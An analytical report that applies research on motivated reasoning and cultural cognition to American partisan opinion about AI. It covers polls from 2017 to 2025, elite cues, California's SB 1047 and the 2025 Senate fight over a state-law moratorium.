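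Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. In the skin-cream version, numerate people did better whatever their politics, and three quarters of the most numerate tenth were right. In the gun-ban version, only 57% of that group were right, and numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues explain that people stop at the easy answer if they like it. If they don't, they look for a different answer, but only numerate people can do the harder sum needed to find it.

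The experiment's statistical model estimated how much more likely partisans were to get the right answer when it was welcome than when it was unwelcome. The gap was 45 percentage points among people with high numeracy and 25 points among people with low numeracy. The claim that numeracy makes bias worse rests on the 20-point difference between those gaps, which has a margin of error of ±16 points. The true difference could be only 5 points. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that politics affects how people read a table than that numeracy strengthens the effect.

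### Changing the remedy while keeping the evidence

If people reject evidence because accepting it would embarrass their group, offering the group a remedy it likes should make the evidence easier to accept. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* with about 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. One group first read a news story in which scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. A second read that scientists wanted more investment in geoengineering, large-scale technology to counteract warming, and a third read about paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, compiled from real ones, reporting that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought.

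People with opposing worldviews disagreed less about whether the article was sound if they had read about geoengineering than if they had read about emission limits. Hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 standard deviations higher, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The shift in both groups supports the theory because it suggests that egalitarians had been giving the article extra credit when it came with a remedy they liked.

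Kahan wrote in a 2015 essay that polarization "dissipated" among people who had read about geoengineering, but the working paper supports a weaker claim. Disagreement in the geoengineering group was about the same as in the group that read about traffic lights, so the story about emission limits increased disagreement and the one about geoengineering didn't reduce it. The stories also made no significant difference to how much people disagreed about the danger of climate change itself. A congenial remedy may prevent some extra hostility to new evidence, but this experiment gives little reason to think it can undo an existing division.

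### Most risks never divide the public

Kahan argues that such division over risk is exceptional. In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, he accuses researchers of "ignoring the denominator", meaning that they study the few risks that divide people and overlook the many that could have divided them but did not. In a 2014 national survey of 1,800 people, the correlation between political outlook and perceived risk was between −0.50 and −0.65 for global warming, private gun ownership and fracking. For the other six risks he plots, including genetically modified food, artificial sweeteners and radio waves from mobile phones, it was never stronger than −0.11. Squaring these correlations shows that political outlook accounted for 25% to 42% of the variation in perceived risk in the first three cases and about 1% at most in the others.

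People don't understand the science of sweeteners any better than the science of climate. Kahan says that on most subjects they do well by trusting the people around them, because every large group contains people who know who the real experts are. That stops working when a fact becomes entangled in what he calls "antagonistic cultural meanings", so that taking a position on it means taking a side. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook are sceptical of motivated reasoning, but they also found very little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contentious scientific issues.

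A determined campaign doesn't always tie an issue to people's cultural identity. Supporters of labelling genetically modified food spent $25 million on referendums in Oregon, Washington and California, three states that lean left, and lost them all. After twenty years of campaigning, fewer than half of Americans knew that genetically modified food was already in supermarkets.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, shows how hard it is to forecast public opinion from laboratory results. Kahan's team gave some of 1,850 Americans a balanced account of its risks and benefits and gave the rest no information. Most had barely heard of it. Without the account, the team's model estimated that about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. With it, the estimates were 86% for hierarchical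 individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians. Yet nanotechnology was one of the six undivided risks in the 2014 survey, even though activists had been warning about it for a decade and shops were selling well over a thousand products that used it. Most people still knew little about it, and nobody prominent was telling them which side to take.

Kahan says less about why some facts acquire rival meanings and others don't. In a 2015 essay, he attributes this partly to chance, as more groups judge more scientific claims, and partly to people who stir up conflict for strategic gain. Unless someone can measure the meanings before the public divides, this explanation is nearly circular, because the meanings are inferred from the division they are supposed to explain.

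### The numeracy effect fails to replicate

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding that numerate people are more biased. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, lists four papers from 2020 to 2022 that did not find this effect. In 2017, Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters had disputed an early report of a failed replication, so later researchers knew they would need a convincing sample.

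Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a large probability sample of Americans on five contentious issues. People again read the table more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics, but numerate people did better whether they liked the answer or not. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) also found a clear bias towards results that suited people's views. It found no significant evidence that numeracy changed the direction of that bias, but the estimate was too uncertain to count as evidence of no effect.

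The original experiment had a wide margin of error, so the larger and better sample should carry more weight. Numeracy probably helps people read unwelcome evidence more than the original experiment suggested. The finding that people read welcome evidence more accurately has held up.

### Prior beliefs without a motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, raise the deeper difficulty that someone who cares only about the truth can look exactly like someone defending a group. Members of rival groups already hold different beliefs about the facts and trust different sources, and a person who cares only about the truth should take both into account when judging new evidence.

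Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that a chemical is dangerous, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Both believe that half of all studies are sound and always get the right answer, and that the other half are no better than a coin toss. A new study finds that the chemical is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is sound is

0.5p / (0.5p + 0.25),

where p is the person's earlier belief that the chemical is dangerous. For Ann this is 62% and for Bob 29%. They disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, and neither has any motive except accuracy.

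Two people who read the same report can move further apart if they trust its source differently. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that a chemical is dangerous, Bob is 20% sure, and a laboratory then reports that it is. Ann thinks the laboratory would report danger 90% of the time if the chemical were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't, so her belief rises to about 95%. Bob thinks the laboratory belongs to activists who would report danger 90% of the time either way, so he stays at 20%. The gap between them grows from 60 points to about 75. If Bob had trusted the laboratory as much as Ann does, he would have moved to about 53%, and the gap would have shrunk.

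This reasoning weakens several of Kahan's results. In one experiment, his team described highly qualified scientists to 1,336 Americans. Participants tended to accept a scientist as an expert on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control only if the scientist agreed with their own cultural group. Kahan takes this as evidence of group loyalty. But a person who is already confident that the climate is warming has an honest reason to doubt the judgement of a scientist who denies it.

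Two kinds of evidence suggest that prior beliefs aren't the full explanation. Stagnaro and colleagues found the advantage for congenial results even after controlling for prior beliefs, although surveys measure such beliefs imperfectly and the controls may have missed some of their influence. The geoengineering experiment is also hard to explain by prior beliefs alone, because readers were randomly assigned to stories and the groups should have started with the same views. Trust could still explain the result if the call for emission limits made some readers suspect that climate scientists have a political agenda.

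The two explanations lead to different advice. If the problem is distrust, a messenger Bob trusts can change his mind with ordinary evidence, but if the problem is loyalty, the messenger has to show that people like Bob can accept the evidence and still belong to their group. In practice both explanations call for a messenger from Bob's own side, which is one reason they have been so hard to tell apart.

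### Group conflict without any evidence

Both accounts assume that people are reacting to information. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) show in *Us vs Them* that beliefs can shift without any. They surveyed 12,960 Americans on ten issues, half economic and half cultural. Some participants first chose the economic enemy that people like them found most threatening, from a list that included billionaires who evade taxes, big business, trade union activists and communists, and then described their own side and the other. Others chose a cultural enemy. A control group first answered questions about threatening animals and chose its political enemies at the end.

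Thinking about the conflict first increased disagreement between the opposing groups by 8% to 35%, depending on the issue. It affected factual beliefs, such as how often immigrants commit crimes, as well as policy opinions, and the results held among independents. Gennaioli and colleagues think people move towards a stereotype of the side that is on their minds. People with mixed views, such as religious voters who favour redistribution, moved left or right depending on which conflict came first.

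The experiment supports Kahan's general point that group identity shapes beliefs about facts, but its result can be explained without assuming that people twist evidence to protect themselves. Participants' answers were measured within a few minutes of the reminder. They had also said, issue by issue, whether they expected the two sides to disagree, which may have prompted some of them to answer as a typical member of their side would. Either way, a survey that puts questions about party conflict before questions about AI could find a wider partisan gap than one that uses the opposite order.

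### What the theory can predict about AI

Kahan's argument about the personal consequences of mistaken beliefs applies better to some AI risks than to others. One person's opinion on whether AI will escape human control has no effect on whether it does, so that person would lose nothing by adopting their group's view. Someone who wrongly trusts a chatbot's medical advice, or wrongly assumes that their job is safe, may be harmed by the mistake. The theory therefore predicts that group loyalty would distort beliefs about extinction and loss of control more than beliefs about AI in daily life. A partisan gap found only in beliefs about daily life would be evidence against it.

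If one side did adopt fear of AI as a sign of group membership, the division would probably last. Each side would treat the scientists who agreed with it as experts, and would draw its own lesson from an accident. A warning that came with a call for strict regulation would put off people who dislike regulation, even if the evidence were good. The failed replications do not overturn these predictions, and most of them hold whether the cause is loyalty or distrust. Kahan's stronger claim, that skill at reasoning would itself increase the division, is much less certain.

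The theory can't predict whether AI will acquire rival meanings or, with much confidence, which side would be more afraid of it. Egalitarians have reason to suspect a technology owned by very rich companies, and hierarchical individualists should play down its risks if they respond to AI as they do to environmental risks. But Kahan also notes that a person who dismisses environmental risks may be very worried about threats to social order, and people could easily see AI as one of those. Americans might also never divide over AI by party, just as they haven't over nanotechnology. That depends on what politicians, companies and campaigners tell them, which Kahan's theory takes as given.

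## 2017 to 2024: early surveys find no settled party line on AI

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) is a useful starting point because its survey took place in June 2018, when hardly any American politician had told voters what to think about AI. The two researchers, then at the University of Oxford, had the polling firm YouGov question 2,000 American adults. They grouped people by the party they identified with and kept independents separate, so their party figures probably leave out independents who lean toward a party.

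### Party and support for AI in 2018

People tended to favor AI, but not strongly. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's full survey report, found that 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Support was 57% among college graduates and 29% among those with no education beyond high school.

Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, but nobody seems to have thought of this as a party position. The regression in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* puts the difference at 0.20 standard deviations, give or take 0.12, among people of the same age, sex, education, income, religion and experience with computers. That is about the same as the gap between men and women (0.17) and smaller than the gap between people with and without programming experience (0.30). The party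 difference corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.10, so party accounted for about 1% of the variation in support. Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) listed Republicans among the less supportive groups, along with women, low earners and people over 72, and described these groups as the least likely to help design AI.

Party was an even weaker predictor of views on governing AI. Zhang and Dafoe showed each person five of 13 problems, such as surveillance, biased hiring software and autonomous weapons, and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully. Democrats rated importance 0.13 points higher than Republicans on a four-point scale, with a margin of error of ±0.14. That figure describes only hiring bias, the regression's reference issue, so party differences on other issues could be larger. Age made a much bigger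 difference, with about 85% of people over 73 calling each issue very important, compared with 40% of people under 38.

An earlier poll had found the same agreement between the parties about regulation. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) reports that 74% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats favoured national regulation of AI in an April 2017 Morning Consult survey of 2,200 Americans. But 48% of respondents had heard little or nothing about AI, and only 37% supported regulation strongly, so these opinions could change quickly if people had a reason to change them.

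The 2017 poll also shows how easily a question can produce alarm. Half of the respondents agreed that AI was "humanity's greatest existential threat", and 31% disagreed. A year later, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated 15 global risks one at a time. They considered harm from AI less likely than almost all the others, and as likely as harm from synthetic biology. People who haven't thought about a subject tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the second result is probably closer to what people believed.

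Zhang and Dafoe also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 34% of Americans expected it to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction. Americans were split on developing it, with 31% in support and 27% opposed. Support did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, though Zhang and Dafoe caution against reading much into the party results because the differences are small and the margins of error wide. The survey would have detected a large party difference, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

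Party mattered more when a question about AI overlapped with an existing political dispute. Democrats were much more opposed than Republicans to police use of facial recognition, a split that resembles earlier disagreements about policing. In 2019 Google set up an outside ethics board for AI and soon dissolved it after employees and campaigners protested against two members, including Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Zhang and Dafoe cite both cases as signs that AI would not stay out of partisan politics.

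They also found that only 26% of people had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies. Yet trust in governments, companies or international bodies did not predict whether a person supported developing AI. Earlier studies had found that trust did predict support for genetically modified food and nanotechnology. At least in 2018, then, people could distrust the government to manage AI and still support developing it, so a partisan gap in trust might not have led to a partisan gap in support.

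### Values and ideology in 2021

Three years later, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked beyond party affiliation to the cultural worldviews that Kahan had used to explain disputes over climate change and guns. They surveyed 3,524 American adults from an opt-in panel, with quotas for age, sex, race and region. They also surveyed 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech, most of whom already worked in computing or another technical field.

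All respondents answered questions on four values. Kahan's scales measured individualism and egalitarianism. A third scale measured aversion to risk in everyday life, and a fourth measured distrust of technology, with statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether it should be used, carefully managed and regulated by the government.

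The structural equation model treats opinion as a chain that starts with a person's background, including political orientation (from strong liberal to strong conservative), and the four values. These may affect how much benefit the person expects from AI, and all three may affect what the person wants done with it. The computer estimates the strength of every link at once, finding the numbers that best reproduce the correlations in the answers. To test whether values added anything, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed the direct links from values to opinions about AI and fitted the model again. The table gives the share of variation in each opinion that each version explains.

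| Opinion about AI | With the links from values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| It will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| It should be used | 47% | 46% |
| It should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
| The government should regulate it | 20% | 8% |

Adding values to the model more than doubled how much it explained about opinions on careful management and regulation. It made almost no difference for opinions about use, because both versions included expected benefit, which predicts those opinions very well. Both versions also included political orientation, so the right-hand column shows that ideology and all the other background facts together explained rather little about opinions on governance.

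Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the distrust scale included the statement that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and people who believe that are likely to worry about AI. The table combines the four values, so it doesn't show how much individualism and egalitarianism would have added without distrust of technology. The direction of the links is also an assumption, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that a model with links running in different directions could fit the same data equally well.

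Distrust of technology lowered support for using AI, as expected, and individualism raised it, as it does for most technologies. Egalitarians were also more supportive than other people, although they are usually more suspicious of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that they may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. Risk-averse people were slightly more supportive too. Nobody had predicted this, and it may only mean that the scale measured caution about other things.

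Conservatives expected less benefit from AI than liberals did and were more hesitant to use it, but they were less willing to have the government regulate it. However, they were more supportive than liberals of autonomous weapons and of AI that predicts where crimes will happen, so their hesitation wasn't a general dislike of AI.

On climate change, individualism, hierarchy and conservative politics all push a person towards less concern. On AI in 2021, individualism made people keener and conservatism made them warier, though many Americans are both individualists and conservatives. Republican leaders would therefore have struggled to find a line on AI that suited their own voters, and Democrats had little reason to campaign against a technology that their egalitarian voters rather liked. This reading goes a little beyond the evidence, since O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed each scale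 separately and did not report on hierarchical individualists as a group. They also asked about AI's benefits, use and regulation rather than its dangers.

On five-point scales, the students scored 1.17 points higher than the public on support for using AI and 0.82 higher on its benefit to society. They also supported careful management slightly more, by 0.28 points, but did not support government regulation any more than the public did. The students distinguished more sharply between uses and overwhelmingly supported AI in medicine and self-driving cars, while the public gave similar answers about almost every use.

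Training may not explain why the students' answers differed from the public's. The students were 81% male, and they were younger, richer, more liberal, more egalitarian and less distrustful of technology than the public. Most of those traits are associated with support for AI anyway, and the student sample was too small for the full model. Self-interest is another possible explanation, but it fits only some of the answers. The students were slightly less likely than the public to think that recommendation systems benefit society, although the industry that employs many of them makes a great deal of money from these systems.

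### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months most Americans had heard of it. A survey of local policymakers ran before this change, in 2022, and again after it, in 2023. The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, along with some benefits for innovation and infrastructure. Many felt unprepared to make decisions about it. A majority supported government oversight and specific policies on data privacy, safety, fairness and unemployment caused by AI.

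Democratic local officials supported regulation more strongly and more consistently in both years, but Republican support grew between 2022 and 2023, and by 2023 a majority of Republican officials were in favour. This matters because, in Fiorina's account, officials and activists sort first and voters follow. If Republican politicians had been preparing to make opposition to AI rules a party cause, support among their local colleagues should have fallen rather than risen. Two survey waves can't show whether the change lasted, and city and county officials influence national opinion less than senators or presidents do.

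### Concern about AI in daily life, 2021 to 2024

The best data on the trend in public opinion come from Pew, which has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Pew Research Center, 2022) reports that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in November 2021. By August 2023, the Democratic figure had risen to 46%. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives a later Republican figure of 50%, 9 points lower than in 2023, which puts the 2023 figure at about 59%. All these figures include people who lean toward each party.

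The partisan gap was therefore −14 points in 2021 and about −13 in 2023. Concern rose quickly over those two years, by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, with almost no sorting by party. Pew questioned 11,201 people in 2023, so the margin of error on that year's gap is only 2 or 3 points, and a large change would have been visible.

Nearly all of the rise in concern came after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 37% of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. The share was still 51% in August 2024. Republicans remained the more concerned party throughout.

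Opinion did not polarize in 2023 either, though the middle shrank. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reports that the share of people who were equally concerned and excited fell from 45% in 2021 to 36% in 2023. The share who were more excited also fell, from 18% to 10%, as opinion shifted toward concern. The chance that two randomly chosen adults would give opposite answers, one mainly concerned and the other mainly excited, fell from about 13% to 10%.

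Pew's question doesn't measure fear of catastrophe. In 2021 Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why in their own words. Of these, 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% the loss of human connection. Only 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful, or about 3% of all adults.

The 14-point gap between the parties is wider than the 4-point gap on global warming in Gallup's 1997 poll, though Gallup's figure probably leaves out leaners and its question was about facts rather than feelings. The early AI results look unsettled because the political differences ran in different directions on different questions. Republicans worried more about AI in daily life, conservatives were less keen on regulating it, and in 2018 party made no clear difference to support for very advanced AI.

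### Why Republicans worried more

Differences in age and education can explain only a little of the partisan gap in concern about AI. Republicans tend to be older than Democrats, and older people worry more about AI. In 2023, 61% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those under 30. If the share of over-65s were 10 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and the share of under-30s 10 points lower, that difference would raise Republican concern by about 2 points. People without a bachelor's degree were 8 points more concerned than graduates in 2021, so having 10 points fewer graduates would raise a party's concern by less than 1 point. Zhang and Dafoe had already used a regression to compare people of similar age, education, religion and income, and still found Republicans less supportive of AI.

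A better explanation may be that many Republicans associated AI with technology companies they believed were working against them. The same Pew survey in 2021 asked about the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information. Majorities of the public thought these algorithms were causing political censorship and the wrongful removal of news, and Republicans were substantially more negative about them than Democrats. Polling by the research firm Public First also found Republicans especially worried about biased AI. If this explanation is right, Republican concern depended partly on who seemed to control the technology, and it could fade if those people changed political sides. No survey from these years tests the idea directly, for instance by checking whether Republicans who were angry about content moderation were also the ones who worried about AI in general.

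Some Republicans may also have been reacting to a Democratic president. Pew ran its whole series up to 2024 under Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021. But Republicans were already less supportive of AI than Democrats in June 2018, when Donald Trump was president, so Biden can't have created the difference.

### Extinction risk reaches national politics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The best-known people warning of extinction from AI were scientists and businesspeople whose party most voters could not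 have named, whereas climate change had reached a mass audience in 1997 through a Democratic president and vice-president.

Polls from that spring suggest that Republicans were, if anything, more likely than Democrats to believe the warning. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey two weeks before the statement came out, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 and 60% of people who had voted for Biden agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future. The survey asked people whether they agreed with an alarming sentence, which probably inflated both figures, and it grouped them by their 2020 vote rather than by party. In other polls, people typically said they worried only a little about extinction from AI, and they rarely picked AI as a top threat to human survival. The belief was therefore common but weakly held, which left politicians of either party free to take it up.

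For a while, members of both parties in Congress treated AI as a risk. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, organised a series of closed meetings on AI in late 2023 with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and another Republican senator joined a Democrat and an independent in proposing federal oversight to prevent AI from helping anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. None of these proposals became law, but voters who followed them would not have learned to associate fear of AI with one party.

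Biden's executive order of October 2023 linked AI policy more clearly to the Democratic Party. It required developers training models above a very high computing threshold to notify the government and share their safety test results. It also covered discrimination, workers' rights, consumer protection and many other issues, so someone who disliked Democratic policy on civil rights had a reason to dislike the order even if they had no view on whether AI was dangerous.

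The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the platform offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." This was a fairly strong elite cue against the order, but the platform did not deny that AI could be dangerous. In 2024 the party had not moved from opposing the policy to disputing the risk, as opponents of a climate treaty had done when they went on to dispute the science behind it.

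Few voters can have learned much from the platform directly. A survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2024) early that year found that 27% of Americans and 22% of Republicans had heard "a lot" about recent developments in AI. The parties still agreed about a danger that was in the news. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank in Washington, reported that 71% of Americans feared AI-generated content could manipulate elections, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. In Public First's polling, only 23% thought it was a good idea to try to create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

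### The mixed alliances over SB 1047

The fiercest political fight about catastrophic AI risk in these years was among Democrats. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. Developers who neglected these duties would have faced legal action if their model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

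Hinton, Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill. So did Elon Musk, who owned an AI company and had endorsed Trump six weeks earlier. Anthropic, after obtaining amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several leading Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose two founders had also backed Trump that summer. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill in August. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

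Party leaders gave voters no clear guidance on SB 1047. Among Democrats, Pelosi and Newsom opposed the bill and Wiener supported it, while prominent Trump supporters were on both sides. Zaller's model predicts no partisan gap when leaders send mixed signals like these. But the bill did set companies and investors against would-be regulators in a state run by Democrats. Companies and investors that expect more such bills from Democratic states have a reason to look for Republican allies in Washington.

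The first sign that the public might be realigning came just after the 2024 election, in a self-funded survey by a sociologist at Stony Brook University. Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, had been asking 11 new people a day since April 2024 whether they supported further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average in the first month was about +1, or "somewhat agree". From December 2024 onwards, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats, counting people who lean toward either party. The respondents are volunteers from an online panel, and only about 330 answer each month across all parties, so the December result alone proves little, but it carries more weight because Republicans stayed ahead afterwards.

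Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power in Washington. Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress, which fits this explanation, but they also held all three in June 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe found them less supportive of AI than Democrats. By the end of 2024, many more people had heard of AI, and some of the best-known owners of and investors in AI companies had publicly sided with Trump.

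## 2025: the parties reach equal concern while Republican leaders split

In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults its question about AI in daily life and found that the partisan gap of earlier years had disappeared. Anderson and Bishop report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited. Since August 2023, the Republican figure had fallen 9 points and the Democratic figure had risen 5.

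The national average does not show this. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 50% of all adults were more concerned than excited in 2025, only 2 points lower than in 2023.

The gap between the parties went from about −13 points in 2023 to +1 in 2025, and this 14-point change is too large to be sampling error. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error of ±2.4 points for the 2,355 men in the June survey, and each party's group was probably about that size. That makes the margin roughly ±3.4 points on the 2025 gap and a little over ±4 on the change since 2023.

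Answers to this question therefore became less sorted by party, which had helped predict them in 2023 but predicted almost nothing in 2025. Gender made more difference in 2025, when 55% of women and 45% of men were mainly concerned. The parties also gave similar answers to other questions. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and that 21% in each party thought people were making a bigger deal of AI than it deserved. By contrast, on a similar question about climate change in 1997, Republicans were already 10 points more likely than Democrats to say the news exaggerated global warming.

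### Consensus or crossing lines

Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* treats the Pew result as a rare consensus. That reading is consistent with the numbers, since half of each party was mainly concerned and only about a tenth was mainly excited.

But the parties could also have shown equal concern in 2025 because their trends were crossing. Between August 2023 and June 2025, concern fell by about 5 points a year among Republicans and rose by nearly 3 a year among Democrats. If those trends had continued, Democrats would have been about 9 points more concerned than Republicans by the middle of 2026, and the 2025 match would have been due only to the timing of Pew's survey. If the parties had reached a consensus, the gap should have stayed near zero.

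Extending a straight line is a crude way to forecast opinion, so it matters why each party moved. Democratic concern rose by 20 points from 2021 to 2025, but 15 of those points had come by August 2023, while Biden was president and Republican concern was rising almost as fast. A reaction against Trump therefore can't explain most of the Democratic increase. After August 2023, Republican concern fell, which accounts for 9 of the 14 points by which the gap changed.

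Age explains little of the change in the gap between the parties. Republicans are older on average, and from 2023 to 2025 concern fell by 7 points among adults aged 50 to 64 and by 5 among those over 65, while it rose by 5 among those under 30. But if the share of Republicans in each of the two older groups were 5 points higher than the share of Democrats, and 5 points lower in each of the two younger groups, these trends would have moved the gap by only about 1 point.

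Newcomers could explain somewhat more, because the Republicans gained supporters around the 2024 election. If a tenth of the party's supporters in 2025 were new and none of them were mainly concerned, the Republican figure would have dropped from 59% to 53%. Even that unrealistically generous assumption doesn't explain the whole drop, so some people who were already Republicans probably changed their minds.

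Republicans may have become less worried about AI for at least two reasons. Partisans may relax about a technology when their own president promotes it, as Jones suggested after finding Republican support for AI ahead of Democratic support from December 2024. Technology companies may also have stopped looking like enemies to Republicans. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the heads of several large technology companies sat near Trump at the inauguration. If Republicans had been worried about AI because of who controlled it, that worry should have faded around then. Answers to Pew's question can't distinguish between these explanations.

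A question about companies gives some support to the reading that the parties were passing each other in opposite directions. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, Pew Research Center found, the figures were 53% and 65%, while the average for all adults was still 59%. Here too the parties moved in opposite directions while the average stayed the same, but they began level and ended 12 points apart. It is therefore hard to see the June 2025 result as a settled agreement, though half of each party was worried at the time.

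### Trust in the regulator

In March 2025 the parties still disagreed widely about whom to trust to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop report that in a Pew survey of 3,605 adults that month, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a gap of 18 points. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than the United States, while 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union, a gap of 21 points in the other direction.

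Such answers probably reflect people's feelings about governments more than their feelings about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, and in every one outside the United States, people who viewed the United States favourably were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view did, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, as did 15% of people on the left. That 38-point difference is about twice the partisan gap among Americans.

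Trust is somewhat related to attitudes to the technology. In Brazil, 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, against 30% of those who were mainly concerned. But Republicans and Democrats were about equally excited in June 2025, so excitement is a poor explanation for the 18-point gap in trust between them in March, and which party held the White House is a much better one.

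### Republican leaders divide over state laws

The new administration encouraged Republicans to view AI favorably. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That summer Trump announced a plan for "global dominance" in AI. McDermott and Sanders reported for the Associated Press that the plan included cutting environmental rules so that companies could build AI supercomputers faster. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the predictions of AI "doomers" were wrong.

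The 2024 Republican platform had attacked a policy, but Vance and Sacks also played down the danger of AI. That kind of cue is more worrying if AI is to avoid becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did. Not all Republicans agreed with them, and the split became public over preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from regulating AI themselves.

Stanford researchers counted 131 AI regulations in 43 states since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). In May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on such laws, and the House included a ten-year version in Trump's budget bill. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for companies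 including Microsoft and Meta, and Sacks supported it.

Many Republicans outside Washington opposed the AI moratorium. The opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, led the governors.

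*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, for a five-year ban meant to spare state laws protecting children and country musicians. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. The Senate struck it 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

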